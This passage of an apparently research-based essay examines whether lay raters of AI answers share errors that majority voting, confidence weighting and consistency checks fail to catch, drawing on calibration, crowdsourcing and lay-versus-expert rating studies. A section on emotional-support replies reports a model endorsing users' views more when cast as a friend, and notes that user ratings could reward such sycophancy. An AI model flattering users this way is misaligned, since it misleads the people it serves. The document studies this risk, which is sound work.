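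Evidence can also be a statistical rule, such as one that uses a teenager's record to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons of such rules with professionals' judgment, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rules were more accurate in 63 comparisons, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no difference. The rules also made mistakes often, but they gave the same weight to the same facts every time.

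For the third question, past accuracy is a better qualification than rank. DellaVigna and Pope learned more about forecasters' accuracy from one forecast with a calculable answer than from a professor's title or citations. A developer who tests raters on questions with well-established answers could likewise give more weight to those who do well. Because experts can be skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, the test questions would have to closely resemble the disputed ones.

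Three questions about interest rates need three different standards. Answers to "Do higher rates usually lower inflation?" should be judged against published estimates, which on average agree with most economists. Those estimates should outweigh the views of the majority of households, who expect the opposite, and of the minority of experts who agree with those households. "Will inflation be below 2% next December?" calls for a forecast, and a rater with a doctorate has little more right than anyone else to mark down a careful answer for giving the wrong number. The answer to "Should the central bank accept higher unemployment to bring inflation down?" depends on whose losses matter more. An economist can correct an answer that gets the size of those losses wrong, but people who might lose their jobs are just as entitled to say whether lower inflation is worth the higher unemployment.

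## Whether raters' confidence or their numbers reveal shared errors

A developer can check raters' choices about interest rates against published estimates. For most questions that users ask, nobody has looked up the evidence, so the developer has only the votes and perhaps how sure the raters say they are. Premise 3 is that neither reveals a shared error. If raters were usually hesitant when they were wrong, or usually disagreed with one another, a developer could find the doubtful questions from the ratings alone and send only those to an expert.

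### Measuring confidence

Hong and colleagues use the standard names for three meanings of "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got eight out of ten answers right when you got six. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, such as saying you are 90% sure that inflation will be between 2% and 3% when half of your predictions of this kind turn out wrong.

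The same people can be overconfident in one way but not another. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, asked 593 American adults to judge the accuracy of 18 headlines about cancer. On average, respondents thought they had done better than about 62% of Americans, which is too high for a typical person. But when estimating how many headlines they had judged correctly, the median respondent guessed one too few.

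The most useful question for a developer is how sure a rater is of a particular choice. Suppose a rater compares two answers to each of ten questions and, after each choice, says how likely that choice is to be right. A rater who is only guessing should say 50%.

| Stated confidence | Choices | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

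The bias index is the measure of overconfidence that Hong and colleagues used with their students, average confidence minus the share of right answers:

Bias index = (1/N) × Σ(cᵢ − pᵢ)

N is the number of choices, cᵢ is the stated confidence in choice i, and pᵢ is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rater was 78% confident on average and got 60% of the choices right, so the index is +18 percentage points. A positive number means overconfidence. Hong and colleagues caution that the index can rise because people become surer or because they make more mistakes, so researchers should also report confidence and accuracy separately.

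A calibration curve plots the last column of the table against the first. For a perfectly calibrated rater, the two columns would match and the curve would rise. This rater's curve falls, from 75% to 67% to 33%. The bias index partly hides this miscalibration because the rater was underconfident about the four choices at 60%, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Expected calibration error avoids this offset by ignoring the direction of each gap. It averages the gaps of 15, 13 and 67 points, weighted by the number of choices in each row, and comes to 30 points.

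The direction of the curve matters more for premise 3 than the size of the bias. If a rater is always 20 points too sure, the developer can subtract 20, and the choices with the lowest confidence are still the most likely to be wrong. But if the developer asked an expert to check only the choices that the rater in the table was least confident about, they would miss two errors that the rater made with complete certainty.

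### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about misplaced confidence is that the least able people overrate themselves the most. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them to rate themselves. On the logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than only about 12% of the students. According to *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*, these students put their ability at the 68th percentile and their score at the 62nd.

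Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people make mistakes and also fail to see them, because, for example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one. A lay rater comparing two answers about inflation may make mistakes and miss them for the same reason.

Critics reply that this pattern can arise without any special lack of insight. One possible cause is regression to the mean. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the lowest scorers have, on average, been unlucky, so even an accurate view of their own ability looks inflated next to their score. Another possible cause is that people make similar optimistic guesses. If everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 53 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 23, even though all had equal insight. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A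 Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point to the limits of the scale, since someone near the bottom has little room to guess too low.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation on 151 students and graduates. Participants solved 48 visual puzzles, which measured their skill, and then 90 more, rating their confidence after each of the 90. Using separate sets of puzzles greatly reduces the effect of luck. Poor performers were worse at judging which of their answers were right, but no worse than their grasp of the puzzles would predict. They were also less confident than good performers, as they should have been. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the scores, rather than a lack of insight, produced almost all of the pattern.

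Other evidence favours Kruger and Dunning. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning's reply earlier in 2022 to a magazine article by two of the same critics, cites a study that sorted economics students by their grades in previous courses instead of by the exam whose result they were estimating. The effect was smaller but still present. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, reports two studies that each gave grammar or logic tests to about 4,000 people, and compares two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In the first model, people start with a favourable view of themselves, but everyone is equally good at telling whether an answer is right. The second model, in which low scorers are also worse at telling whether an answer is right, fitted the data better.

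Researchers still disagree about other abilities. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, challenged a study that had found no Dunning-Kruger effect for intelligence, mainly over how it converted people's self-ratings. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reanalysed the data with Hiller's preferred conversion and again found no effect. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* found no strong evidence of the effect in that ability.

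The disagreement is mostly about causes. Low scorers in these tests do overrate themselves on average, and IASE's *Statisticians React to the News* notes that this is worth knowing even if statistics fully explains it. A developer therefore can't expect weak raters to realise they are weak and skip the questions they would get wrong.

However, the Dunning-Kruger effect is about differences between people, whereas shared errors occur on questions that most people, including able ones, get wrong. Dunning describes an experiment that comes closer to premise 3, in which people estimated how much £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people assume that the money grows by £5 every year, so they answer £200 and are quite confident. People without such a theory are more aware that they don't know. Dunning concludes that the effect is strongest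 when people hold a systematic misconception about the task. This may also be why the poor performers studied by McIntosh and colleagues were suitably unsure, since hardly anyone has a folk theory about visual puzzles.

### How well crowd workers know their own ability

Many of these participants were students, whereas many raters are paid online workers. *It's Getting Crowded!* (Gadiraju, 2017) reports a study of 2,000 workers on CrowdFlower. Each answered 15 logic questions from one of eight American school grades, then estimated their own score, their rank and other workers' average score. Among workers who passed the attention checks, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated themselves by about 30 percentile points on average, while the highest-scoring quarter underestimated themselves by about 4. As the questions became harder, the best workers also began to overestimate themselves.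 A lawyer who is well calibrated about contracts may similarly be overconfident about inflation.

Gadiraju then tested whether self-assessment could help select workers. Three hundred workers judged whether each of five tweets was positive, negative or neutral, and guessed how many they had got right. Of the 110 who got at least four right, 70 had guessed their score to within one. Fifty of these 70 then judged 30 more tweets and were right about 94% of the time. Another 50 workers, whom Gadiraju selected only for getting at least four of the five tweets right, were right about 78% of the time.

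The two groups had almost the same scores on the five-tweet test, so knowing their own score seems to have distinguished the better workers. But the first group had to return after an email invitation, while the second started straight away, and people who bother to return may be more careful. The gain was also smaller, nearly 6%, when Gadiraju repeated the comparison on an image-checking task.

These experiments are good evidence that calibration can identify careful workers, but they don't show that it can identify people who believe a folk theory. Few people have a mistaken theory about whether a tweet is cheerful. A worker could rate the tweets accurately, know it, and still be certain that higher interest rates push up prices.

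Overconfident people may also resist a correct answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions along with advice from an AI system. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little, and explanations of the advice didn't help. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes and explained them made their self-assessments more accurate. But people who had underestimated themselves then used the advice less well, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI system. Someone who is sure of the borrowing-cost theory may well dismiss a good explanation of the demand effect in the same way, although rating an answer is not the same as taking advice.

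Self-assessment is a less useful guide when people work with a chatbot, as some raters do. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved law-school admission problems with a language model's help. In the first, they scored about three points higher than people normally do without help, but overestimated their scores by about four points. The usual difference in overconfidence between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared. Koch also describes a study in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rater's confidence may therefore partly reflect the length of the answer.

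### Fast and decisive reviewers

Developers can record how quickly raters decide and how often they change their minds, even without asking how sure they are. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, did this with six months of records from Docyt, whose software uses a model to categorise financial transactions. The records cover 541,621 reviews in which 483 bookkeepers confirmed or corrected the model's category.

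Sinha and Pandey gave bookkeepers a separate score for their work with each client. Bookkeepers scored higher if they were fast and consistent and rarely revised their own decisions. Sinha and Pandey then checked whether the bookkeepers' corrections "survived", meaning that no other bookkeeper overturned them.

Sinha and Pandey divided bookkeepers who rarely revised their decisions into those with a correction survival rate of at least 85% and the rest. On average, 99.2% of corrections survived in the first group and only 5.2% in the second. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers had divided the groups by survival rate. But the behavioural score didn't reveal the second group's poor results, and was slightly higher for that group, at 76.2 compared with 70.1. People can be quick and decisive because they know the answer or because they don't stop to think.

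Overall survival stayed at about 99% regardless of how long a bookkeeper had worked with a client. Sinha and Pandey infer that calibration is a stable trait rather than something people learn on the job. Such a high overall rate also implies that the second group made very few of the corrections, so the problem may be smaller than the contrast between 99.2% and 5.2% suggests.

However, checking whether corrections survive can't reveal an error that all the bookkeepers share. If they all believe a payment belongs in the same wrong category, nobody overturns the mistake, and it counts as a good correction. A developer who judges raters by how often colleagues agree with them will also miss the errors they share.

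### What a majority vote corrects

Developers often collect several ratings of the same answers and take the majority's choice. If 11 raters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has the same chance p of choosing the right one, the chance that most of them are right is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11, and the sum covers every outcome in which at least six are right. The table shows the result, along with the same calculation for 101 raters.

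| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Adding raters makes the more popular answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. In Andre and colleagues' household survey, nearly twice as many people expected an interest rate rise to increase inflation as expected it to reduce inflation. If a third of raters choose the correct answer, the majority of a panel of 11 will be right only about 12% of the time.

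Raters who never talk to one another can still share an error, because they may all have picked up the same false belief from shopping or from films. Their average accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose that raters are right 75% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the remaining third, where a folk theory misleads them. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 11 raters would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 75% if each rater had a 60% chance of being right on every question. The majority would be wrong on nearly all of the folk-theory questions and already right on nearly all of the others, so adding a thousand raters would barely change the result.

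The developer also can't tell the two kinds of question apart by how closely the raters agree. Raters split about 75 to 25 in favour of the right answer on the ordinary questions, and about 70 to 30 in favour of the wrong answer on the questions with shared errors, so a rule such as "send close votes to an expert" would miss most of the shared errors.

On many everyday tasks, though, the majority is right more often than its share of the vote suggests. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, examined 39 sets of human labels for tasks such as describing images and detecting toxic comments. They treated the winning label's share of the vote as its confidence. Majority votes were usually underconfident, so when 70% of raters agreed, they tended to be right more than 70% of the time. In one set, where raters judged whether one sentence followed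 from another, the majority's share of the vote differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.9 points (the expected calibration error).

The same researchers found that more elaborate methods generally made the opposite error, overconfidence. One of these, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of everyone's answers and gives reliable raters more weight. Its expected calibration error on the sentence task was smaller, at 6.8 points. These methods also have no outside source of truth, so if most raters hold the same folk theories about most of the questions, a method that learns reliability from agreement will treat the few people who are right as unreliable.

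Singer and colleagues can reduce these errors by adjusting the stated probabilities, but the adjustment requires some questions with known answers. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. This assumption allows for questions that most people get wrong, but the adjustment can't identify them among the questions without known answers.

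### Giving confident raters more weight

A developer could also count confident votes more heavily, one of the remedies AISI proposes to study. The psychologist Asher Koriat tested when confidence is a good guide in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. He found that confidence followed an answer's popularity more than its truth. People who chose the right answer were more confident than those who chose the wrong one on questions that most people got right, but less confident on questions that most people got wrong.

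Koriat proposes that people choose an answer by calling considerations to mind, and feel sure when most of these point the same way. Because people have similar experiences, they tend to think of the same considerations. For example, people easily think of how higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so it seems obvious to them that prices will rise.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired people's answers after the experiment and took the more confident person's answer to each question. These answers were more accurate than those of the better individual in each pair when most people were right, but less accurate when most people were wrong. Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness. Suppose seven of 11 raters choose the wrong answer with 80% confidence, and four choose the right one with 65% confidence. Weighting raises the wrong answer's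 share of the vote from 64% to 68%.

Koriat's results concern general knowledge, and confidence may behave differently when raters compare two full answers. The results are still a strong reason not to weight ratings by confidence in a field with known folk theories, unless the developer first uses questions with established answers to check that confident raters in that field are more often right.

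### Asking raters what others will say

In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to identify the correct answer when only a minority gives it. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect almost everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to say yes. Suppose 35% of people say no, but people predict on average that only 25% will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, so the method correctly chooses it even though most people said yes. In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin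 lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method depends on the correct minority knowing that they are a minority. Suppose a third of raters say that higher interest rates lower inflation, and the other two-thirds expect only 20% of people to say so. If the correct third expect 30% to agree, the average prediction is about 23%. The actual share, 33%, is higher than predicted, so the method gives the right answer. But if the correct third think the answer is obvious and expect 70% to agree, the average prediction rises to about 37%, which is above the actual share, and the method gives the wrong answer.

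People who know something often assume that others know it too. In Gadiraju's study, the best workers overestimated other workers' performance by about 17 percentile points, more than the weakest workers did. An economist who has taught first-year students probably knows what the public believes about interest rates, but a lay rater who remembers the right answer from school may not. The method therefore seems most promising when some raters know both the evidence and the popular misconception.

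### When crowds match professionals

Groups of lay people can do well on subjects that might seem to need professionals. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Lay people rated each article from its headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched each one in full. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals agreed with one another.

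The professionals agreed only moderately, so this standard was not very demanding. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found weaker results for 135 popular stories that people rated within three days of publication. Neither simple voting nor machine-learning models that used the lay ratings matched professional fact-checkers. Both did best with ratings from people who knew a lot about politics.

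The first study is still evidence against distrusting lay raters in general, and so is the key-pressing experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, in which online workers ranked the incentives better than the experts did. In both cases, many of the mistakes probably cancelled out. Republicans may be too ready to believe a false story about a Democrat, and Democrats one about a Republican, so a balanced group corrects for both. A developer can't correct a mistake this way when nearly everyone makes it. For example, 83% of Americans agreed with the false statement that people with amnesia typically forget their own names, so having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not have helped.

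### Ratings from people with no opinion

A wrong rating may come from a rater who has no opinion (a non-attitude) rather than from a wrong belief. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated the same political questions months or years later.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF are not genuine preferences either. They propose four checks on whether a rater has a stable view:

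1. Does the rater give the same item a similar score on different occasions?
2. Does the score stay similar when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
3. Does it stay similar when the order of presentation changes?
4. Does the rater take a consistent position across different items about the same value?

The first two checks used existing ratings on scales of about 100 points. In the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot replies, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs of nearly identical items. In PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot, the figure was 36% for pairs of similar requests, although some of those requests differed in meaning.

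One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but a score of 0 to a request with much the same meaning.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had scored the same reply very differently. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, and 14 as preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers looked only at cases that were already inconsistent.

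Inconsistent raters also affected the overall result in PluriHarms. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Random scores needn't cancel out, because someone who picks numbers at random will average near the middle of the scale, which is too low for a clearly harmful request.

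The new verdicts may not be more accurate. Nobody had an independent standard of harm to check them against, and removing raters at random would also have changed some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer would have to test raters directly.

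### Why a folk theory passes the same checks

Consistency checks can catch a rater who has no opinion, but someone with a settled folk theory will pass them. A person who firmly believes that memory works like a video camera will give the same answer next month, even if the question is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else.

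Removing inconsistent raters can make a shared error look more certain. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 20 know the right answer, 40 believe a false folk theory and 40 guess, half of them correctly. The wrong answer wins by 60 votes to 40. If the developer removes everyone who guessed, the wrong answer wins by 40 to 20, so its share rises from 60% to 67%. The remaining data are more reliable, in that the same raters would vote the same way again, but less accurate.

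Some shared errors, however, are not settled beliefs, and a check that changes what raters are thinking about can detect some that simple repetition would miss. In the experiment by Andre and colleagues, households predicted less inflation after a question about demand for firms' products. Repeating the original inflation question might not reveal this instability, because the same wording could bring borrowing costs to mind each time. Asking about demand first on only one of two occasions might reveal it.

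Consistency checks might well flag ratings of housing answers that depend on people's unstable beliefs about whether new homes lower rents. But people blame landlords more consistently, and if that habit leads raters to prefer an answer that leaves out the housing shortage, their ratings would probably pass the checks.

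## How lay and expert ratings of AI answers differ

Premise 4 is that raters favor answers that match an error many of them share. Surveys of belief can't establish this, because raters choose between whole answers, which also differ in tone, length and clarity. A rater who believes that higher interest rates push prices up might still choose the economists' answer because it is better explained.

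The best evidence would come from studies in which laypeople and experts rate the same answers and someone also checks which are correct. Hardly any studies do all of this, and most that come close are about health.

### Laypeople, clinicians and a GPT-4 judge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of expert, lay and LLM ratings. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, then generated two answers to each, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-3.5, both now old models. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field and explained their choices. Ten laypeople per field and an LLM judge, GPT-4, compared the same answers. The table shows how often they agreed.

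| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople and the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Experts and the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and other experts | 75% | 72% |

A judge picking at random between two answers would agree with anyone about half the time, so 60% agreement is not much better than guessing.

The researchers had predicted that the LLM judge would agree more with laypeople than with experts. They argued that developers mostly use lay raters for RLHF, so a model trained this way may learn lay preferences and apply them when judging. If they are right, premise 4 holds for these fields, and replacing lay raters with an LLM judge would save money but preserve the raters' errors.

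The study is weak evidence for that conclusion. The judge's rates are all multiples of 4%, so each is probably a count out of 25 questions. If so, the gap between laypeople and experts is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health, and either gap alone could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001, but their calculation seems to treat ten people's ratings of the same question as independent.

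The table also doesn't show how often laypeople and experts chose the same answer. In dietetics, laypeople differed from the judge on about five questions and experts on about nine. Laypeople and experts therefore agreed on 84% of the questions if the five were among the nine, but on only 44% if the two sets didn't overlap. These results are compatible with either a lay preference for worse answers or a fairly close match with the experts.

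Even if the gap is real, lay ratings may not have caused it. The judge may favor the same qualities as laypeople for some other reason. Its explanations most often cited detail and comprehensiveness, and it tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Experts also valued detail, but sometimes found an answer too detailed. One psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If laypeople also take detail as a sign of quality, they will agree with the judge whether or not it was trained on their ratings. The two explanations can overlap, since training on lay ratings may be why the judge favors detail.

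Laypeople and the judge may also have missed the same mistakes. One answer told a person which disorder they probably had based on a few vague symptoms, which a psychologist called harmful. The judge often overlooked problems of this kind. Raters who don't notice an error can judge the answers only by their style and organisation, and they may well agree about those. A third possibility is that laypeople and the judge both mostly picked GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, while experts rejected its answers more often for reasons of substance.

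Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with laypeople by the same amount. Each change amounts to one question out of 25, which is too few to support any explanation. A better test of the training hypothesis would compare the same model's choices before and after RLHF.

### Raters near a topic and raters deep in it

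Expertise is also a matter of degree. A labour economist knows more about interest rates than a lawyer does, but less than someone who studies central banks. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences matter when people judge long AI-written reports about computer science. Four specialists each judged reports on five existing questions within or near their expertise. Then the same four and a mathematician each wrote five questions about a topic they knew intimately and judged the reports on those.

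An LLM judge agreed with the raters' overall preferences in 65.0% of comparisons on nearby topics and 57.3% on topics the raters knew intimately. The researchers conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. Szymanski and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but in this study all the raters had relevant training.

The difference is small, though. The judge agreed with the raters in 39 of 60 comparisons on nearby topics and 43 of 75 on their intimate topics. That gap could be due to chance, and the questions and one of the AI systems also changed between the two parts. The result was reversed for identifying irrelevant paragraphs, where the judge matched the raters in 54.7% of comparisons on their intimate topics and 43.3% on nearby ones. The raters' judgments were also not a firm standard. When two of the raters compared the same reports in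 a larger set, they agreed only 55% of the time, partly because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when only one rater declared a tie.

In a follow-up, the researchers went back to cases where a rater and the judge disagreed about relevance and showed the rater the judge's reasons. Raters insisted on their own answer in 15% to 17% of cases, about equally often on topics they knew intimately and on nearby topics. But they switched to the judge's answer more often on nearby topics, while on topics they knew intimately they were more likely to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. Someone with general training may therefore be persuaded by a plausible explanation that a specialist would regard as only one view among several.

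### Studies in which LLM judges side with experts

Two studies of emotional support reached the opposite conclusion from Szymanski and colleagues. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 conversations in which one speaker shared a problem and the other offered support. People wrote most of the supportive replies, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI answers. For each conversation, three experts, a changing group of crowd workers and three language models answered the same subset of 21 questions, such as whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

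Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies by a recent model, GPT-5.6, to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied to each post three times, once as a close friend, once as a therapist and once without a role. Two clinically trained raters, 94 American adults and two LLM judges looked for three kinds of behaviour:

- Soothing, such as treating the user's feelings as understandable.
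- Reframing, such as offering another interpretation of what happened.
- Endorsing, such as agreeing with the user about who is to blame.

Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about anyone. An AI answer could soothe the user ("That sounds really disappointing"), reframe the situation ("Could something have come up?"), or endorse the user's view ("She's being selfish").

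Both studies measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting makes large disagreements count more than small ones.

| | Experts with one another | LLM judges with experts | Laypeople with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, median of 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Chi and colleagues, soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.53 |
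| Chi and colleagues, reframing | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Chi and colleagues, endorsing | 0.40 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.41 |

The last two columns compare the judges and the laypeople with the experts' average or median, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. So the judges' higher figures for endorsing don't mean they outperformed the experts. But the judges came closer to the experts than the laypeople did in every row.

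Better models probably don't fully explain the contrast with the GPT-4 judge, because GPT-4o, one of the three judges in the study by Kumar and colleagues, performed about as well as the other two. The task may matter more. These three judges answered narrow questions, with examples or definitions to guide them, whereas the GPT-4 judge had to choose the better answer overall. The older study gives this idea only mixed support. When Szymanski and colleagues asked specifically about accuracy, the judge agreed with psychologists 80% of the time, up from 60% on the overall question, but its agreement with dietitians fell to 56%.

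### What lay raters miss

In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Higher scores alone would do little harm to preference data, since they needn't change which reply wins, but misreading a reply does more harm. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of the four crowd workers agreed, while the other three thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or shown understanding.

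In 48% of the conversations where the experts saw a dismissive reply, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way. The workers on one set of conversations had received an hour of training, but neither this nor averaging several workers' scores brought them up to the experts' level.

On six questions about how understood, accepted or cared for the person with the problem would feel, however, crowd workers came closer than experts to that person's own ratings, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. These ratings, which the researchers had for one set of conversations, are the nearest thing to a correct answer about how a reply makes someone feel. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd workers and the people with the problems may both just have been polite, in which case their generous scores would match even if the crowd workers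 had no insight into how those people felt.

Endorsing was the hardest behaviour for laypeople to notice. Chi and colleagues looked at the 30 cases in which both clinically trained raters had marked some form of endorsing. Most of the lay raters also marked it in 18 of those cases (60%), compared with 86% for soothing. With only 30 cases, the true rate for endorsing could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

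GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less when playing a friend than when playing a therapist, but laypeople rated the two roles almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They could tell the roles apart to some extent, guessing correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The lay raters here were indifferent between the right and wrong replies. If raters split evenly, training neither encourages a model to take the user's side nor discourages it. Premise 4 requires most raters to prefer the wrong reply because they share an error.

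It is also debatable whether endorsing is an error. If the friend who cancelled dinner really is selfish, a reply that agrees is accurate as well as kind. The clinically trained raters agreed only modestly about when endorsing occurred. The lay raters were also reading about strangers' problems, whereas many people who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own. A user who is still angry may like endorsement considerably more than these raters did, which would make sycophancy a greater risk with ratings from users than with ratings from paid workers.

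### Preferring a model to a professional

Other studies compare a model's advice with a professional's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected advice from ChatGPT and a specialist lawyer on each of 18 British legal problems about traffic, planning and property. A hundred laypeople then rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

Half of the participants didn't know who wrote each answer, and they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw a label on each answer and rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. When the researchers repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people, ChatGPT's advice again scored higher, at 7.08 to the lawyers' 6.82. In a further experiment, 110 people could tell ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers' only slightly better than chance.

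Schneiders and colleagues did not score the answers to any of the 18 problems for correctness, so the ratings don't show whether laypeople preferred worse advice. Some of ChatGPT's answers do conflict with the lawyer's. In one case, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised the user to comply, but the lawyer said that a fence within the legal height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, someone who trusted ChatGPT might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

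Length does not seem to explain why lay people in the experiments preferred ChatGPT's advice, which averaged 124 words compared with 170 for the lawyers'. ChatGPT used more difficult language, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken this for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while models often sound sure. A preference for confident answers would be a problem in economics, where the careful answer often depends on circumstances.

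*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) did take accuracy into account. It found that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. They rated high-accuracy AI answers higher than the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy may have made some difference. As with endorsement, the raters' main failing was that they didn't notice a difference, rather than that they preferred the worse answer.

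Experts sometimes prefer the model's answer too, and in those cases the lay preference is not a sign of error. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. They paired a therapist's reply to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and didn't tell raters that a model might have written some of the replies. The 150 laypeople rated all three models' replies above the therapists' replies for clarity, support, respect, answering the question and overall appeal. So did 23 licensed therapists, who also found the models' replies more professionally acceptable.

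The therapists' ratings have limits. Each therapist rated replies to only three questions, and many of the differences in their ratings are not significant under a stricter statistical test. Therapists may also write less carefully on a message board than when helping a client. Nobody measured which reply would have helped the people who asked the questions more. Since therapists get better feedback on their wording than on long-term results, their agreement with laypeople is better evidence about tone and clarity than about the quality of the advice.

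Neither group wanted models to replace therapists. About three-quarters of the laypeople would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist than to a model. Among the therapists, 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a model for the kind of advice a client gets in a session. Both groups judged single replies favourably but doubted their source, a doubt that raters of AI answers rarely have a chance to express.

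### Economics and public policy

Very few studies appear to have had laypeople and experts rate the same AI answers about economics or public policy. This is a serious gap because the worry about overconfident raters concerns these fields. Each existing study covers only part of the comparison.

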